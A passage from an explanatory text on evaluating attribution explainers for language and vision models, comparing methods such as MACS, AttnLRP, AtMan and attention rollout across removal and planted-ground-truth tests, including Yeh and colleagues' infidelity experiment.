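Large differences between explainers are more likely than small ones to remain when the test changes. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* tested four explainers on 350 questions whose answers appear word for word in a passage. One test measured how highly each explainer ranked the words of the answer. The other removed the least influential words and, separately, the most influential ones, then compared the effects on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model.

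| Method | Ranking of the answer's words (higher is better) | Removal test (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| MACS (the paper's own method) | 0.601 | −0.118 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | −0.126 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | −0.021 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.147 | −0.039 |
| Random | 0.113 | 0.003 |

In both tests, MACS and AttnLRP do much better than AtMan and Attention Rollout, and all four do better than random scores. But the order within each pair reverses from one test to the other.

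VTRACE also kept its lead on insertion and deletion across six sets of visual questions, whether the test altered only the image or both the image and the question. These tests share a procedure and a measure of output, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated tests. Smaller differences between methods were less consistent. On one set of questions, AttnLRP beat another method, FlashTrace, on insertion when only the image changed (0.563 against 0.555), but lost when both changed (0.529 against 0.554).

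SmoothGrad no longer ranked above GradCAM when the test used generated edits, and random attributions no longer ranked high once Huang and Chan controlled the number of words. In both cases the researchers had identified a specific flaw in the earlier test, which is a better reason to trust the new ranking than the fact that it is different.

### Planted ground truth

Researchers who already know which part of the input a model relies on can score an explanation without removing anything. Yeh and colleagues made images with a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. They trained one classifier on images whose picture always matched the caption, and another on images where they had often swapped in a picture of the wrong animal. The first classifier learned to rely on the picture and the second on the caption. Sixteen people then looked at explanations and guessed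 which half each classifier used.

| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Optimised for infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

Guessing at random would give 50 percent, so three of the four explanations were almost useless for this task. Ranking the explanations by infidelity gives the same order as ranking them by correct guesses, which supports infidelity as a measure. But the optimised explanation had an advantage because its perturbations removed exactly the left or right half of the picture. A tester who didn't know where the evidence was would have had to choose other regions.

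Planting an answer also doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. Yeh and colleagues checked this by giving the classifiers only one half of each picture. The second classifier scored 98 percent with the caption alone and 50 percent with the animal alone. This is convincing evidence that it used the caption, but the check is itself a removal test. The question-answering experiment has weaker ground truth, because nobody verified that the model relied on the marked words rather than on related words nearby.

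Even a verified answer identifies only which parts of the input the model uses, not how much credit each should get. The two sides in the dispute over the fill can agree that a model does not use a correlated feature and still disagree about whether crediting it is an error.
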